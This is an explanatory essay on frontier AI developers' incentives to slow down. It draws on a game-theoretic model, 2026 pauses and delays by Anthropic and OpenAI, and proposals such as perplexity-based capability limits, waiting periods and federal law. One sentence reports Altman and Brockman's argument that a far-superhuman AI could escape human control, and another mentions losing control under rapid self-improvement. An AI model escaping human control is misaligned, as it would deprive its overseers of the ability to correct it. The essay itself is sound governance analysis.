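In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set *h* at 0.9, between them. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival continues at 1. After 0.2 units of time, both firms and the threshold have reached 0.30. The leader's payoff, as a multiple of its initial rate of profit, depends on what happens next. The first two figures below come from the paper, and the third follows from its formulas.

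| What the firms do | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows down, but its rival keeps racing after catching up, so the leader races again | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, and both firms keep to the threshold after the rival catches up | 0.3699 |

Slowing down leaves the leader about 0.005 worse off if its rival doesn't respond and about 0.025 better off if the rival does, so it is worth trying if the leader thinks the chance of a response is above about 17%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a company can have good reason to slow down first even if it expects its rival not to respond.

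Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm that prioritizes safety advances at half the speed of one that races, and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

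The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real developer does. It also fixes the speed of safety progress, *g*, although a developer can speed up safety research by moving more people to it. If the risk were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, for example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper limit from 1 to 0.8, and endless racing would no longer be possible.

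### Mythos Preview, OpenAI's pause and Gemini 4 Argon

A company that withholds a finished model while it works on the next one delays customers' access but not necessarily its own research. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, to give selected organisations time to repair vulnerable software. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

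In four months, the best score on Epoch AI's index typically rises by nearly five points, about three times as much as in six weeks. Withholding Mythos may therefore have hurt Anthropic's business more than its later, more famous delay did. Anthropic kept developing models, however, and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI pursued Anthropic's business customers that spring, but it had good reasons to do so anyway, so its campaign doesn't show that it was exploiting Anthropic's caution.

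OpenAI went further in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman later said this had a "real competitive cost". Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that late that month OpenAI also gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it had done worse in safety tests. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work.

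OpenAI kept selling its existing models while its rivals released new ones. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon later that month. Both companies must have started work on these models long before OpenAI's pause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and figures it published five days later showed that it had a stronger model internally. The events of September therefore delayed OpenAI somewhat, but it remained among the leading developers.

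Altman and Brockman complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. According to the model, restraint is hardest to sustain under this uncertainty.

Argon is the weakest example of restraint. Google limited access to it at first, but a developer may release a model gradually for many reasons, including a shortage of computing capacity. Google also replaced Argon on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

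Google was more careful with a version of Neon that finds and repairs security flaws, offering it only to vetted security professionals (Mediasat, *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks*, 2026). Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos 5.2 while selling Fable 5.2 to everyone. A developer can protect the public this way without slowing its research.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay of 30 November is closer to a pause in the model's sense, because the company postponed training a more capable AI model. It moved pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Constantin reports that it also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which pushed back some launches.

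Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the next model's weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the year. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and begun training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News.

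Anthropic continued smaller experiments and kept selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released three weeks earlier. It also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The rule allows research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

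Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. The blog still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 26 October prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights. If this was the same delay, rivals who read the prospectus knew about it five weeks before Amodei's essay made headlines.

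OpenAI responded to the essay within hours by proposing common limits, but it did not announce a delay of its own. Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement the day before. Neither statement suggests that Anthropic's rivals had slowed down to match it.

### Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's share price

At first sight, Google seems to have used Neon to take advantage of Anthropic's caution. It released the model 23 days after the prospectus disclosed Anthropic's delay and 12 days before Amodei announced the delay more widely. In a comparison published by Google, Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*. Opus did better on two programming tests, and two larger models ranked above Neon. By the end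 of November, some developers were moving their spending from Anthropic to Google.

However, Google could hardly have planned, trained and tested Neon in the three weeks after the prospectus came out. At most, it could have brought the launch forward. The delay can't explain why customers moved in November, because they were comparing Neon with models that Anthropic had already finished. Even without the delay, Anthropic would only have started pretraining its next model that month. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will lose them in 2027, when the next model comes out later than planned.

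New models also appear so often that one will frequently follow a rival's announcement by chance. Suppose two rivals each release a notable model every six weeks on average, at random times and without reacting to anyone. The chance that at least one of them releases a model in the three weeks after any given announcement is about 63%. Showing that Google reacted to Anthropic would require knowing when Google had originally planned to launch Neon.

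Restraint may still work even if a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only then shows whether it is willing to cooperate. For Google, the relevant evidence would be what it does once it believes it has caught up with Anthropic.

Anthropic's share price is no easier to interpret. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had risen about 7% that morning, when news of the delay came out. But the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the news. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

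The rise makes it unlikely that investors considered the delay a serious loss. They may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, that extra care would prevent a costly accident, or that the law Amodei proposed would hold back his competitors. One day's trading isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### From acting alone to common rules

The delay was a departure for Anthropic, which had usually argued that slowing down required everyone to take part. In June it had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in September that the most effective method was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it would also cover unwilling companies. The prospectus warned investors about what Anthropic could lose by being more careful than its competitors. By delaying on its own in November, the company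 accepted some of that loss.

These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks it can accept a six-week delay on its own but not a year-long one. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Such a pause would remove only the first of Amodei's reasons.

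Amodei's September plan called for embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally some international agreement that includes China. He said at Salesforce's annual conference that month that people were getting only 5–10% of the value that existing AI could provide. If he is right, companies could keep growing for years by selling what they already have, and a slowdown would cost them less than it seems.

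The main proposals for joint restraint differ in how much they would require and of whom.

| Proposal | What would hold developers back | Who would enforce it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Nothing yet, since it asks for the means to slow down | Governments, under an international effort | A limit and a date |
| Amodei's federal law, November | A wait before a new model can help build the next one, and a ban on models whose safeguards are inadequate | The American government | The support of Congress and the President |
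| Pachocki's common limits, November | A level of capability that nobody passes until monitoring improves | The developers themselves | The level, and an agreed way to measure it |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits, November | A cap on how far AI may exceed people, which rises over time | Not specified | A decision on how far is too far |

The letter had 1,386 signatories by mid-September. The "technical and governance tools" it asks for are easier to support than an actual slowdown. A week after the letter appeared, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested what such tools could look like. This group, which forecasts AI progress, proposed four options for American law:

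- a temporary ban on improving frontier models, with all of a company's compute going to serve customers
- a requirement to use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes
- a ban on using AI models for AI research until about nine months after their training
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate

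The second option would greatly change how developers work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at most a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026. The rule would force it to more than double that share and would leave only 5% of its compute for making models more capable. The requirement to publish safety research is meant to stop companies from passing off other work as safety research, because they would have to share the results with competitors.

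### How long to wait before using a new model

The third option resembles Anthropic's 14-day rule and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer. All three would delay a company's use of its newest model to build a better one. The delays differ greatly in length, and their effect also depends on how quickly new generations of models arrive.

If a generation normally took six months and no useful work were possible during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 8%, 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half, and nine months would more than double it. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models. But if AI shortened a generation to one month, even the 14-day rule could lengthen it by nearly half. Fixed waiting periods therefore slow developers most when recursive self-improvement is fastest,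 which is when critics worry most about losing control.

Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess risks before training each new frontier model and again before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade the rules. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it actually follows. An assessor would need the power to reject bad reports.

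### A common measure of capability

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a capability limit and stay within it until they can better understand and monitor AI. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he warns that AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety research would probably not keep up. He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text.

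If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, its score over *N* tokens is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*.

The score is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model that scored 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but he doesn't know which ones.

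Small changes in the score can therefore come with large, unexpected changes in a model's abilities, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the company's progress in that period. Developers also test their models on different data, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

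Pachocki acknowledged these problems and proposed using perplexity together with other measures. He had not said where the first limit should be, and no other developer had publicly responded by the next day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). But OpenAI had revealed its own scores, including those of an internal model, even though this gave competitors a clearer idea of its position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes restraint easier, because a firm that can see its rival's progress has less reason to fear a secret race.

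On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued that society should limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also said that shared standards would stop careful developers from falling behind less careful ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). But a developer that rejected the standards could still get ahead unless somebody enforced them.

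### Antitrust law

An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their models could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could be one. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises developers on how to reduce this risk.

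Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts are usually more tolerant of common technical standards, so developers would probably run less legal risk by agreeing on how to measure perplexity than by agreeing on a limit on how well their models may score.

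Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to a company that decides by itself to wait, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Companies may also ask Congress to impose the same delay on all of them. Anthropic did both on 30 November.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that regulation could have much the same result as an illegal agreement. This is a version of the earlier charge of regulatory capture. The effect depends on the rule. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, while requiring expensive tests and paperwork from every company would protect the leaders.

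In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower progress reduces both firms' income, and they gain from it only by avoiding disaster, whereas members of an ordinary cartel gain by competing less. A real agreement between AI developers could both reduce the risk of disaster and raise profits, since each developer could sell its existing models for longer before a rival overtook it. The companies' profits would therefore not show whether they had agreed to slow down for safety or for money.

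### China, Trump and Jensen Huang

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay by the whole American industry would shorten that lead by about an eighth to a quarter. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each generation of models could shorten it by four to six months over two generations.

The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible, given how Chinese developers have kept up so far. Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could preserve the American lead while American companies slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that fear of China is a weak argument against caution.

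But Amodei's plan eventually requires China's cooperation, and trying to hold China back first may make it less willing to join an international agreement later. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

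The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support for Amodei's September essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". Two days after the essay appeared, he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed in a public phone call that they opposed AI regulation, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. Huang said that safety was an engineering problem, that companies did not have to choose between safety and speed, and that the market already provided enough control. Nvidia sells many of the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

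Asked about competition with China, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CBS that America should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never release a product before it was ready. Dina (2026) writes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks earlier Huang had said AI developers should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control. He can hold both views if he thinks each company should decide for itself when to slow down. But a company that slows down alone still risks losing customers to a rival that sees no danger.

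Trump's opposition is a greater obstacle to Amodei's law than to the developers' own proposals. He signed a voluntary safety accord with several AI companies in September, and Altman suggested that discussions about perplexity could help them carry it out. But a binding speed limit would need an act of Congress, and if Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
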